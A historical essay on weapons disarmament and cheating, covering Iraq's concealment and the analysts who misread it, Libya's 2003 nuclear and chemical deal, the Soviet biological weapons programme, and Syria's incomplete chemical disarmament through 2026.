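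Kamel had shown that Iraq lied about its weapons programmes, but he had also told the inspectors that the weapons were gone. Outsiders remembered the evidence of lying. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, both cited Kamel when they argued for action against Iraq, Democracy Now! reported in March 2003, after a Newsweek reporter had obtained the record of his interview.

### How missing records became hidden weapons

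Two discoveries in 1998 finally ended the inspections. American tests found traces of the nerve agent VX on missile warhead fragments that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical weapons. French and Swiss laboratories got inconclusive results, and Iraq accused the Americans of tampering with the samples. Then, in July, inspectors at air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions that Iraq had used against Iran. It could have helped them account for Iraq's chemical munitions, but Iraqi officials seized it back, partly because they feared that Iran would use it to claim damages. A court jailed the brigadier who had failed to hide it in time, and Saddam set up a committee to purge the weapons industries of similar papers, destroying evidence that might have supported his case.

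By then the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted Saddam gone and that sanctions would last as long as he ruled. Saddam liked to ask his ministers whether they wanted "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped the inspections in October, and in December American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under threat of war and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. Saddam ordered full cooperation, and army units searched their own stores and files for anything left over from the old programmes. To outsiders, these searches looked like a cover-up. Powell told the Security Council about an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study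 found Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the order. The Iraqis were hiding things, but mostly for reasons unrelated to banned weapons. They moved air defence equipment to save it from American missiles and hid papers about Saddam's family and movements.

A 2006 CIA review of the agency's mistakes faulted analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive. In Time's summary of the agency's defence, analysts believed Saddam was lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. That was a reasonable starting assumption, given his record until 1995 and the missiles he was still building beyond the permitted range. The mistake was to treat almost any evidence as confirmation. Analysts took the documents inspectors found as proof that Iraq had hidden things, and assumed Iraq was hiding any that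 were missing.

Saddam's generals had also wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He had boasted of having "something in his hand", and when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had none, they were surprised and morale fell quickly. In March 2003 he confused them again by telling them to hold out for eight days and leave the rest to him.

Saddam could have avoided much of this by letting UNSCOM watch the destruction in July 1991. The UN supervised the destruction of the Al Hakam factory in 1996, so nobody had to take Iraq's word that it was gone. Supervision would not have guaranteed an end to sanctions, but it would have given evidence to governments that favoured lifting them. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, later said that destroying the weapons in secret had done Iraq as much harm as invading Kuwait.

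## Trading a failing programme for sanctions relief in Libya

While American troops were invading Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi's envoys began negotiating with Britain and the United States over Libya's secret weapons. In December 2003 Gaddafi admitted to nuclear and chemical programmes, and over the next few months he let American and British teams remove most of the equipment. Unlike Saddam, who had destroyed working weapons with no inspectors present, Gaddafi disarmed in front of witnesses, though most of what he gave up was a nuclear programme that had never worked.

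### What Libya had bought

Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and soon wanted a nuclear bomb. According to Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libyan representatives tried to buy one from China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and all three refused. Libya then tried to make its own fissile material. It had plenty of oil money but few trained people, and Gaddafi had weakened the state institutions that might have managed such a project. A uranium-processing plant from Japan arrived in 1986 without instructions, and Libyan engineers did not assemble it until 1998.

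Libya's main supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme who ran an illegal network selling nuclear technology. In January 1984 he offered Libya centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the inspectors' overview of the programme, reports that the Libyans declined because they thought the technology too demanding for their country. They bought some information from Khan around 1990 and felt overcharged, but went back to him in 1995. In 1997 his network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of an old design and parts for 200 more. The Libyans did not successfully test one until 2000.

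Libya ordered thousands more centrifuges anyway, raising its order for a newer model from 5,000 to 10,000. Khan's network drew on suppliers in 13 countries to fill it. Pauly reports that Matuq Matuq, the official in charge, paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant, due to be ready by June 2003. Large shipments began arriving in December 2002, but they never included the rotating parts that a centrifuge needs to work. The network also supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Libya had used them and concluded that the country could not have made the weapon's components.

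The inspectors called Libya's account of its nuclear programme "not inconsistent" with their findings, a phrase they used when they had no credible evidence against a statement but too little information to confirm it. They were more confident about the later centrifuge purchases, because they had payment and shipping records. They had less evidence about the earlier years, so the claim that Libya never worked on a weapon rests partly on Libya's word.

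The chemical programme was more advanced. The Arms Control Association reports that Libya showed American and British visitors a significant quantity of mustard agent made more than a decade earlier, ingredients for making more, and empty bombs. Libya declared a stock of about 25 tonnes.

Gaddafi may also have decided against biological weapons. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* cites an American intelligence commission's finding that he had intended to develop them but ended the programme before 1993 because he considered it too dangerous. The visitors of 2003 found no evidence of an offensive biological programme, which is consistent with this. If the finding is correct, this is a rare case of a dictator rejecting a weapon because of its dangers, though he may have been more worried about American bombing than about disease.

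### Lockerbie and the first secret talks

The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya because of terrorism, not its weapons programmes. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991. When Gaddafi would not surrender them, the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya, and later the sale of some oil equipment.

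The United States already had wider sanctions of its own, which hurt because American companies had helped build Libya's oil industry. In 1999 the head of the national oil corporation said his staff were going to junkyards for parts to recondition.

Gaddafi tried to bargain as early as 1992. According to Jentleson and Whytock, his intermediaries told the former US senator Gary Hart that Libya could be flexible about Lockerbie and its weapons. The US government refused to talk until Gaddafi handed over the Lockerbie suspects. The victims' families had great influence in Congress, and any administration that negotiated with him would have had to justify itself to them.

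By 1998 international support for the UN sanctions was weakening, and Nelson Mandela was backing a compromise. The United States and Britain offered to try the two Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Gaddafi feared that the trial would be used to overthrow him, until Mandela and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him that it would not. He handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. The United States kept its own sanctions until Libya dealt with its weapons. Pauly thinks separating the two disputes helped, because Gaddafi could concede on one without settling the other.

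Secret talks with the Americans and British began the following month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. By October it had also offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections. But the Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first, and their intelligence agencies saw no imminent threat from Libya's weapons. The Americans suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential election campaign, and resumed them in October 2001.

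### The bargain of 2003

In August 2002 a British minister, Michael O'Brien, raised Libya's weapons programmes with Gaddafi in person and received an encouraging answer. Tony Blair, the prime minister, followed up with a letter. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam was looking for a way to reach Western intelligence agencies that year, according to *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*. In March 2003 he and Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief, told Britain's MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air", and asked it to involve the Americans. A British official flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began.

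*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reconstructs the negotiations using interviews with officials, including five who had negotiated with the Libyans. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met the Libyans three times in Europe between April and August. The Libyans wanted rewards first and resisted verification. In September Gaddafi received the two men in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He ranted at them for almost fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". He objected to inspections but thought "visits" might be acceptable.

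The CIA had meanwhile penetrated Khan's network and knew that a ship called the BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 3 October, with German and Italian consent, the ship docked at Taranto in Italy, where the authorities removed five containers listed in the paperwork as used machine parts. They missed another container of parts on board, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*.

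Bush and Blair kept the seizure secret, and on 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about it privately. Twelve days later the first team of foreign experts began work in Libya. Saif al-Islam later said the secrecy had reassured his father, because governments looking for an excuse to attack would have publicised the seizure.

The Libyans still tended to admit only what their visitors already knew. In October they gave information about missiles and chemical weapons but maintained that their nuclear work was for generating power. In November Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing centrifuges. When the experts returned on 1 December, the Libyans admitted having a nuclear weapons programme and showed them the documents on weapon design.

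American soldiers captured Saddam on 13 December, the day after the second visit ended. Three days later, Libyan negotiators in London spent six hours resisting a public statement that named each type of weapon. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December. By Pauly's account, Gaddafi did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington, and feared that the Americans would attack once he admitted having the weapons. Blair promised a positive response. Libya's foreign minister made the announcement the next day, and Gaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

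In January 2004 an American cargo plane took away the uranium gas, missile guidance sets and crucial centrifuge parts. A ship collected most of the rest in March, including Libya's longer-range missiles. The visiting teams supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 empty chemical munitions. In an account that Tobey quotes, Donald Mahley, who led the operation, said that his hosts nearly always took his people where they asked to go, and quickly. He explained that word of the decision to disarm had passed down through the Libyan government, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq had had to press an unwilling host for information and access.

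### Why Gaddafi agreed

In the 2004 presidential campaign, Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. Cheney often pointed out that Gaddafi had come forward five days after Saddam's capture. But by then the talks were nine months old, and the Libyans had already shown foreign experts most of what they had. Pauly argues that the capture made Gaddafi hesitate, since he thought he might be next whether he disarmed or not. Robert Joseph, one of the American negotiators, sensed only that it weighed heavily on the Libyans. These accounts are compatible, because fear could have made Gaddafi more eager for a deal even as he trusted it less.

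Critics of Cheney's argument often reply that Libya approached Britain before the invasion, but this objection is weaker than it seems because war was clearly likely in early 2003. Gaddafi may also have felt threatened much earlier. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* (Cigar, 2012) reports a claim by the former foreign minister Abd al-Rahman Shalgam that Bush warned Gaddafi through Algeria's president in 2001 that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Libya did not get rid of them. Shalgam thought this warning was decisive.

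Libya's purchases do not support Cheney's argument. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gaddafi had good reason to take an American threat seriously, yet his officials acquired the weapon documents and paid for the enrichment plant at about that time. Earlier threats had not made him disarm either. When he feared an American attack on his chemical weapons factory at Rabta, he falsely claimed that a fire had destroyed it. Cheney's argument is even harder to reconcile with the offer that Indyk described, which Libya made almost four years before the invasion of Iraq.

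The Carnegie Endowment, like Jentleson and Whytock, gives more weight to sanctions and negotiation. In their account, Gaddafi needed American technology and investment for his oilfields, and in the late 1990s he sided with officials who wanted to open up the economy. This explains why he kept looking for a deal with Washington after the UN had suspended its sanctions. But oil prices were rising, and Libya's oil income rose from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year from 2000 to 2003. Libya placed its largest centrifuge orders in those years, so economic hardship alone does not explain why it disarmed in 2003.

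Pauly thinks Gaddafi wanted relief from sanctions but lacked assurance that disarming would protect him, so he negotiated and kept building the programme in case the talks failed. This would explain why he made peace offers while ordering centrifuges, but it is hard to test because almost any delay can count as a sign of distrust. Pauly also argues that the Americans and British reassured Gaddafi in the autumn of 2003 by showing him how much they knew. The same events support a simpler explanation, that Gaddafi confessed to whatever he could no longer deny.

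Other writers stress how little Gaddafi was giving up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, describes the programme in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* as a series of failed initiatives. Some of her interviewees agreed that it had not amounted to much and thought Libya had got a lot in return. But Saif al-Islam and Matuq told her that Libya had been five years from a nuclear weapon. She considers that estimate unrealistic, and both men had reason to exaggerate what Libya had sacrificed. Gaddafi's spending is better evidence that he took the programme seriously, because he had little reason to spend so much in secret on equipment he thought worthless.

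The programme had been failing for about twenty years, so its weakness can explain why Gaddafi might have given it up for little in return, but not why he gave it up in 2003. The seizure of the BBC China may explain the timing. It showed him that Western spies were watching Khan's network, and his engineers had no realistic hope of finishing the plant without that network.

Libyan government records could settle much of this, but their fate since the 2011 civil war is unknown. The most useful would be Gaddafi's instructions to Matuq in the spring of 2003. The Libyans said that people who knew nothing about the talks had arranged the BBC China shipment before the talks began. If Gaddafi ordered purchases to stop in March, he had probably decided to give up the programme by the start of the Iraq war. If he approved more, he was keeping his options open until the Americans and British caught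 him. A full record of the 1999 offer would show whether it covered the centrifuges and allowed inspectors to look for them. If it did, the invasion of Iraq would explain much less of his decision. Reports from his engineers might also show whether he knew the rotating parts were missing.

For now, sanctions best explain why Gaddafi wanted a bargain, and the exposure of his nuclear purchases best explains why he made a full nuclear confession. The invasion of Iraq probably made him hurry. Several people in this debate had reputations at stake, including Indyk, who ran the early talks, and Bush and Cheney, who needed a success to offset the failure to find weapons in Iraq.

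### What Libya got in return

The United States began easing its sanctions in April 2004 and had lifted most of them by September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism soon afterwards. In October 2007 Libya won a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, which had kept it under sanctions for much of the 1990s.

Many Libyan officials were disappointed with the deal. Less than three years after it, the people Braut-Hegghammer interviewed felt cheated and humiliated. The economic revival they expected had not come, and other governments still treated them as second-class participants at international meetings. They also resented the suggestion that Libya had disarmed for fear of ending up like Iraq.

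The most serious disagreement was over security. According to the Wilson Center, the Libyans sought a guarantee and did not get one, though the negotiators signalled that their countries would sell Libya military equipment. Saif al-Islam nevertheless told a newspaper that the United States had "committed itself to defend us". In 2006 Britain and Libya promised in a joint letter not to use force against each other, but the United States gave no written assurance. Saif al-Islam later said that one of his father's greatest worries about disarming was that Western governments might one day support an uprising against him, as they did in 2011.

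Gaddafi made his grievances public. Cigar quotes him complaining in 2005 that America and other powers should have rewarded Libya with help to develop peaceful nuclear energy. In November 2009 he temporarily halted a shipment of enriched uranium that he had agreed to send abroad. Some observers blamed his anger at not being allowed to pitch a tent during his visit to the United Nations in New York, but Saif al-Islam cited American trade restrictions, slow arms sales and a lack of "respect". The following April Gaddafi was offended again when America did not invite him to a nuclear security summit. He warned that Iran and North Korea would see little reason to copy Libya.

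The United States had probably not broken its word by 2010. Bush had told his negotiators to offer Libya a return to "the family of nations" and no further concessions, and by that standard Libya had received most of what he promised. Gaddafi had also expected aid, weapons and honours. Braut-Hegghammer notes that nobody has established exactly what the negotiators promised or how each side understood it. The talks depended on secrecy, which left Gaddafi without a clear public agreement he could hold the Americans to.

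### The shells he did not declare

Gaddafi had kept some chemical weapons that he never declared. The new government reported them after his overthrow in 2011, and OPCW inspectors confirmed that they included artillery shells made for chemical use. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*, the new declaration brought Libya's total stock of mustard agent to 26.3 tonnes. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* put the amount in shells and bombs at 1.6 tonnes, or about 6 per cent of the total.

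This small share was more useful to an army than the rest because the undeclared shells and bombs were already filled. The mustard agent Gaddafi had declared was in bulk storage, and the munitions he let the visitors destroy were empty. American and British teams had missed the filled munitions in 2004 despite the cooperation that Mahley praised. Tobey treats Libya's failure to declare them as cheating, and it breached the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Libya had joined. The NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* says that Gaddafi had kept two sites hidden, which suggests that his army had not simply lost track of old ammunition, as badly run armies sometimes do.

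Libya was also slow to destroy the mustard agent it had declared. It began in October 2010, almost seven years after the announcement, and had destroyed only a little over half of the agent when a heating unit broke down in February 2011, at about the time the uprising against Gaddafi began. The new government finished destroying the bulk agent in 2013 and the filled shells and bombs on 26 January 2014, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014).

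## Signing a ban and keeping the weapons in the Soviet Union and Syria

Gaddafi gave up most of his chemical weapons but hid some filled shells and bombs. Soviet leaders cheated on a far larger scale, signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then building the largest germ weapons programme any country is known to have had. Bashar al-Assad of Syria falls somewhere between them. He joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but his forces kept attacking Syrians with sarin and chlorine. The biological treaty gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. In Syria, inspectors arrived within weeks but still could not find what Assad had left out of his declaration.

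### A weapons programme inside a medicines agency

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and the government was already expanding the work when the ban took effect in 1975. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, an agency that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some of these, which gave it a reason to own laboratories and fermentation plants, but army officers ran it and its main purpose was to design weapons. The army also kept its own laboratories.

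Much of what outsiders know about the programme's size comes from Ken Alibek, an army doctor from Kazakhstan who became Biopreparat's first deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992. He estimated that about 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the peak, more than half of them for Biopreparat, which had some 40 sites. Defectors have reasons to make their knowledge sound important, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed other insiders, also describe an enormous effort in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history. Many junior employees knew only a cover story.

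Germs deteriorate in storage, so the Soviet Union relied heavily on factories that could start production when war seemed likely. Alibek ran one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the mid-1980s, and said it could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a year. An inspector counting bombs at such a plant in peacetime might have found none.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, and drifted south over houses and a ceramics factory. Alibek later heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because people can catch anthrax from infected livestock. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records.

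The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow repeated the story about meat. Moscow could have vetoed any investigation by the UN Security Council. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their version to American scientists, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading campaigner against biological weapons, found it plausible.

Meselson changed his mind once he could investigate in Sverdlovsk. He and his colleagues worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and published the results in *Science* in 1994. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with that day's wind, and animals had died in villages up to 50 kilometres further along the same line. Bad meat would not have caused deaths in that pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, which showed that the victims had breathed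 in the spores.

The leak was weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it looks in hindsight. Meselson's team calculated that less than a gram of spores might have caused all the deaths, and a laboratory doing legal defensive research could have leaked that much. Outsiders who suspected a weapons programme in 1980 were right, but they could not have proved it without getting inside the facility.

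### Defectors and visitors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to talk. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989 and described a large programme that included work on plague and had continued under Mikhail Gorbachev. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush raised the programme with Gorbachev privately in 1990. They wanted him to succeed as a reformer, so they avoided a public accusation that might have helped his opponents.

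Gorbachev denied the programme, but Soviet papers used in the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) show that a Politburo colleague had written to him about it that May. Alibek said that Gorbachev had approved a five-year plan to expand it in the 1980s. The army had begun to get rid of evidence. In 1988 soldiers soaked a large stock of anthrax in bleach and buried it on an island in the Aral Sea with no foreign witnesses, as Saddam Hussein's men did when they blew up their shells three years later.

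In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Alibek was in charge of making sure they learned as little as possible. His staff cleaned the laboratories and rehearsed their answers beforehand, then used up the visitors' time with long speeches and meals. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors noticed dents in the steel of a test chamber and suspected that explosions had caused them. Their hosts said workmen had made the dents with hammers. The team left convinced that the programme was offensive, but their hosts had not admitted it, and the team had no right to take samples or demand papers.

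Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the programme to Bush early in 1992 and banned the work by decree in April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in that region in 1979, so it suited him to say that the KGB had kept the truth from him. But the admission itself was against his government's interest and fits the physical evidence.

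That September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its non-military laboratories, in exchange for visits to theirs. The arrangement broke down within a few years because Russia would not open the army's sites. No foreign inspector has been inside the main military laboratories, so Biopreparat was the only place where outsiders could check the dismantlement Yeltsin had promised in his decree. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

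### Why the Soviet leaders cheated

The Soviets may have kept their programme because they thought the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought this was a trick. He believed this until December 1991, when he toured four American sites with a Soviet team and saw disused buildings and rusting equipment. When he returned, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the Americans had a programme.

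American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000, Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the Cold War, described an FBI operation that used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons work. The purpose was apparently to make the Soviets waste money. If the reports reached the men who approved Biopreparat, the FBI helped to undermine a treaty that the United States had just negotiated. But nobody has shown that the reports reached them, and Soviet leaders already distrusted Washington.

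The belief also suited people who wanted the programme for other reasons. Stalin's support for the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko had crippled Soviet genetics, and the country was far behind when Western scientists learned to alter genes in the early 1970s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded Leonid Brezhnev that the new methods had military uses. The army then funded biology that civilian ministries would not have funded. The generals got new weapons and hid them from officials who might have objected.

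Suspicion of the United States explains why Soviet leaders might have wanted some insurance. It doesn't explain well why the programme employed tens of thousands of people, since the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an American germ attack. The interests of the scientists and the army explain the growth better. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat with little risk, and signing the ban helped hold the Americans to a promise that Moscow did not intend to keep.

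Brezhnev's Soviet Union was a party dictatorship with a collective leadership, and Way and Weeks would expect more people to be able to object under such a government than in Saddam's Iraq. Collective leadership made little difference to this programme, because only a handful of senior men knew enough to object. Soviet diplomats who defended the country's record abroad often did not know the truth.

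### The Ghouta attack and the bargain of 2013

Assad inherited a chemical arsenal that his father had built mainly as a counterweight to Israel, which has nuclear weapons. In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said that moving or using these weapons would cross a red line. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. American intelligence agencies estimated that more than 1,400 people died, though some counts were much lower. UN inspectors, already in Damascus to investigate earlier incidents, confirmed that the agent was sarin. The Syrian government blamed the rebels.

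Obama prepared air strikes, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part. Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. On 9 September the secretary of state, John Kerry, said in reply to a journalist that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad would not do it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day. By 14 September the two men had agreed on a plan in Geneva, and Syria had joined the treaty.

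L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* describes Assad's decision as a response to Russian and American pressure and a way to avert the strikes. He had shown no interest in the treaty before the threat of strikes, so the threat mattered. Yet he gave way in the second week of September, when the threat was weaker than it had been in August. Even if strikes were fairly unlikely, he may have feared that they could tip the war against him. Russia probably made the choice easier, because it could offer him continued protection if he agreed. Assad also gained from the bargain. Other governments now needed his officials and soldiers to get the chemicals out safely, and the agreement didn't stop him from fighting the rebels with other weapons.

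### What left the country

The plan called for Syria to disarm unusually quickly, during a war. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of equipment at the declared factories in the autumn of 2013. Syrian troops then drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. Syria missed several deadlines and blamed the fighting. In the spring of 2014, a letter on the programme's progress (United Nations, 2014) still urged Syria to finish removing or destroying the last 7.5 per cent of the chemicals. The final shipment left on 23 June. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, and plants in several countries dealt with the rest.

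Most of the roughly 1,300 tonnes was ingredients, because Syria stored the components of its nerve agents separately and planned to mix them shortly before use. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that contractors and governments abroad destroyed all the declared chemicals removed in 2014, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list.

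### The attacks that followed

Chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, before the last shipment had left. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so Syria could legally keep stocks of it, but filling a barrel bomb with it breaks the treaty. Sarin attacks resumed in 2017. The OPCW later blamed Assad's air force for two on Ltamenah in March, and in April another killed scores of people in the nearby town of Khan Shaykhun. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or started making it again. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found chemical traces in the Khan Shaykhun sarin that matched an ingredient from Syria's old stockpile, which makes hiding the more likely explanation.

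Assad's government and Russia denied all of this, but repeated investigations found that the government had used sarin and chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the joint UN and OPCW team's work, so the OPCW set up its own team to identify those responsible.

Meanwhile, Syria kept changing its declaration under questioning. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, Syria had amended it 20 times by October 2024 and admitted to parts of the programme it had left out. The inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues. Some of the early mistakes may have been honest, since a government in a civil war can lose records and whole bases. But Syria usually corrected its account after inspectors had found a problem, and by 2017 its air force was dropping a nerve agent that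 the government claimed not to have.

The OPCW was slow to punish Syria. In July 2020 its executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where the weapons used at Ltamenah had been made and stored, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. Oman Observer reported that 87 countries voted for the suspension and 15 against, among them Russia, China and Iran. The OPCW had never done this to a member before, but losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a ruler who was winning a civil war.

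American air strikes were a heavier penalty. The United States bombed Syrian targets after the Khan Shaykhun attack and again, with Britain and France, after a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. The first strikes did not prevent the Douma attack. Large gas attacks stopped after the second strikes, but by then Assad had retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for gas.

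### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. Israel immediately bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from radicals, according to its foreign minister. The strikes may have made Syria's neighbours safer, but they also damaged evidence. The new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the inspectors in, and they began visiting sites in March 2025.

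Assad had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in his chemical weapons programme. Its director-general told members in October 2025 that many were in unsecured areas and that a third country had bombed some (OPCW, 2025). At a site in the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities had reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Elsewhere, samples from rotting, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

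The main discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' account of the Security Council's discussion, *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Britain called the find further proof that Assad had set out to deceive. The Russian delegate accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and told its supporters to "cool their ardour". By September, with Assad living in exile in Moscow, Russia was praising Syria's progress in destroying the material.

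The evidence strongly supports Britain's conclusion. The weapons were at several sites that Assad's officials had never mentioned in more than ten years of questions, and the army that owned them had used sarin during that time. Poor records might explain one forgotten store, but they are unlikely to explain several. Assad's government probably meant to keep a usable reserve. As with South Africa's Project Coast, the weapons that survived were ones a government could use against its enemies at home.

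The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026, citing a change in circumstances (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from the May discovery. These were the first declared chemical weapons the organisation had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November a team identified more equipment that it believes Assad's programme used.

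Progress on the old questions has been slower. Euronews' *من مخلفات النظام السابق.. منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تتحقق من تدمير 42* (2026) reported on 25 November that the inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 issues and were still working on 19, the same numbers as in May. The OPCW has said that these issues may involve large quantities of agents and munitions, so the 42 bombs are a poor guide to how much Assad kept. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the organisation, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that his country will ever manage a "100-percent accurate declaration". He blames the Israeli strikes, among other things. The war that began in February between Iran and the United States and Israel also forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks.

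Assad's government, which had hidden chemicals, had also failed to report nuclear material, according to the UN nuclear inspectors cited in UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### Cheating with and without inspectors

For the first fifteen years, there were no inspectors in the Soviet Union. Officials only had to keep the programme secret, which they did well in a closed country until Pasechnik defected. Assad had to submit a list, defend it in repeated meetings and amend it when samples contradicted him. This forced him to give up most of his arsenal to make the list believable, though it did not make him honest. The Soviet programme grew after the government signed the ban, while the Syrian one shrank. Inspections were only part of the reason, since Assad was also a weak ruler under threat of attack, and nobody could have threatened Brezhnev in the same way.

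The inspectors in Syria had unusually strong powers on paper. The 2013 decision that set the terms of disarmament let them visit any site that Syria had declared or another member state had named. But to name a site, a government had to know where to look and be willing to reveal what its spies had found. The inspectors also depended on Assad's officials for visas and safe passage through the war.

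Inspectors cannot judge from gaps in a declaration alone how much a ruler is hiding. Neither Iraq's accounts in 2002 nor Syria's added up, but Iraq had no stockpile and Syria had bombs. Evidence from outside the accounts distinguished the two cases, above all the sarin at Khan Shaykhun. A hidden weapon leaves no trace of that kind unless someone uses it.

Russia and China also protected Assad on the Security Council. In February 2017 they vetoed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons, although the Council had promised to respond to violations in the resolution backing the 2013 agreement. A state that helps to arrange an ally's disarmament may later protect that ally from punishment for breaking the terms.

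### What partial disarmament achieved in Syria

The 2013 agreement still achieved more than any amount of bombing was likely to. It removed about 1,300 tonnes of material and closed the known factories without an attack. The air strikes it replaced would have been limited, and Obama's officials did not expect them to eliminate the arsenal. Bombing the stores also risked releasing their contents near towns.

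In early 2014 Israel stopped issuing gas masks to its civilians, which it had done for decades largely because of the Iraqi and then the Syrian arsenal. The Israeli government distrusted Assad and had good intelligence on him, so its decision is better evidence of a reduced threat than anything he declared.

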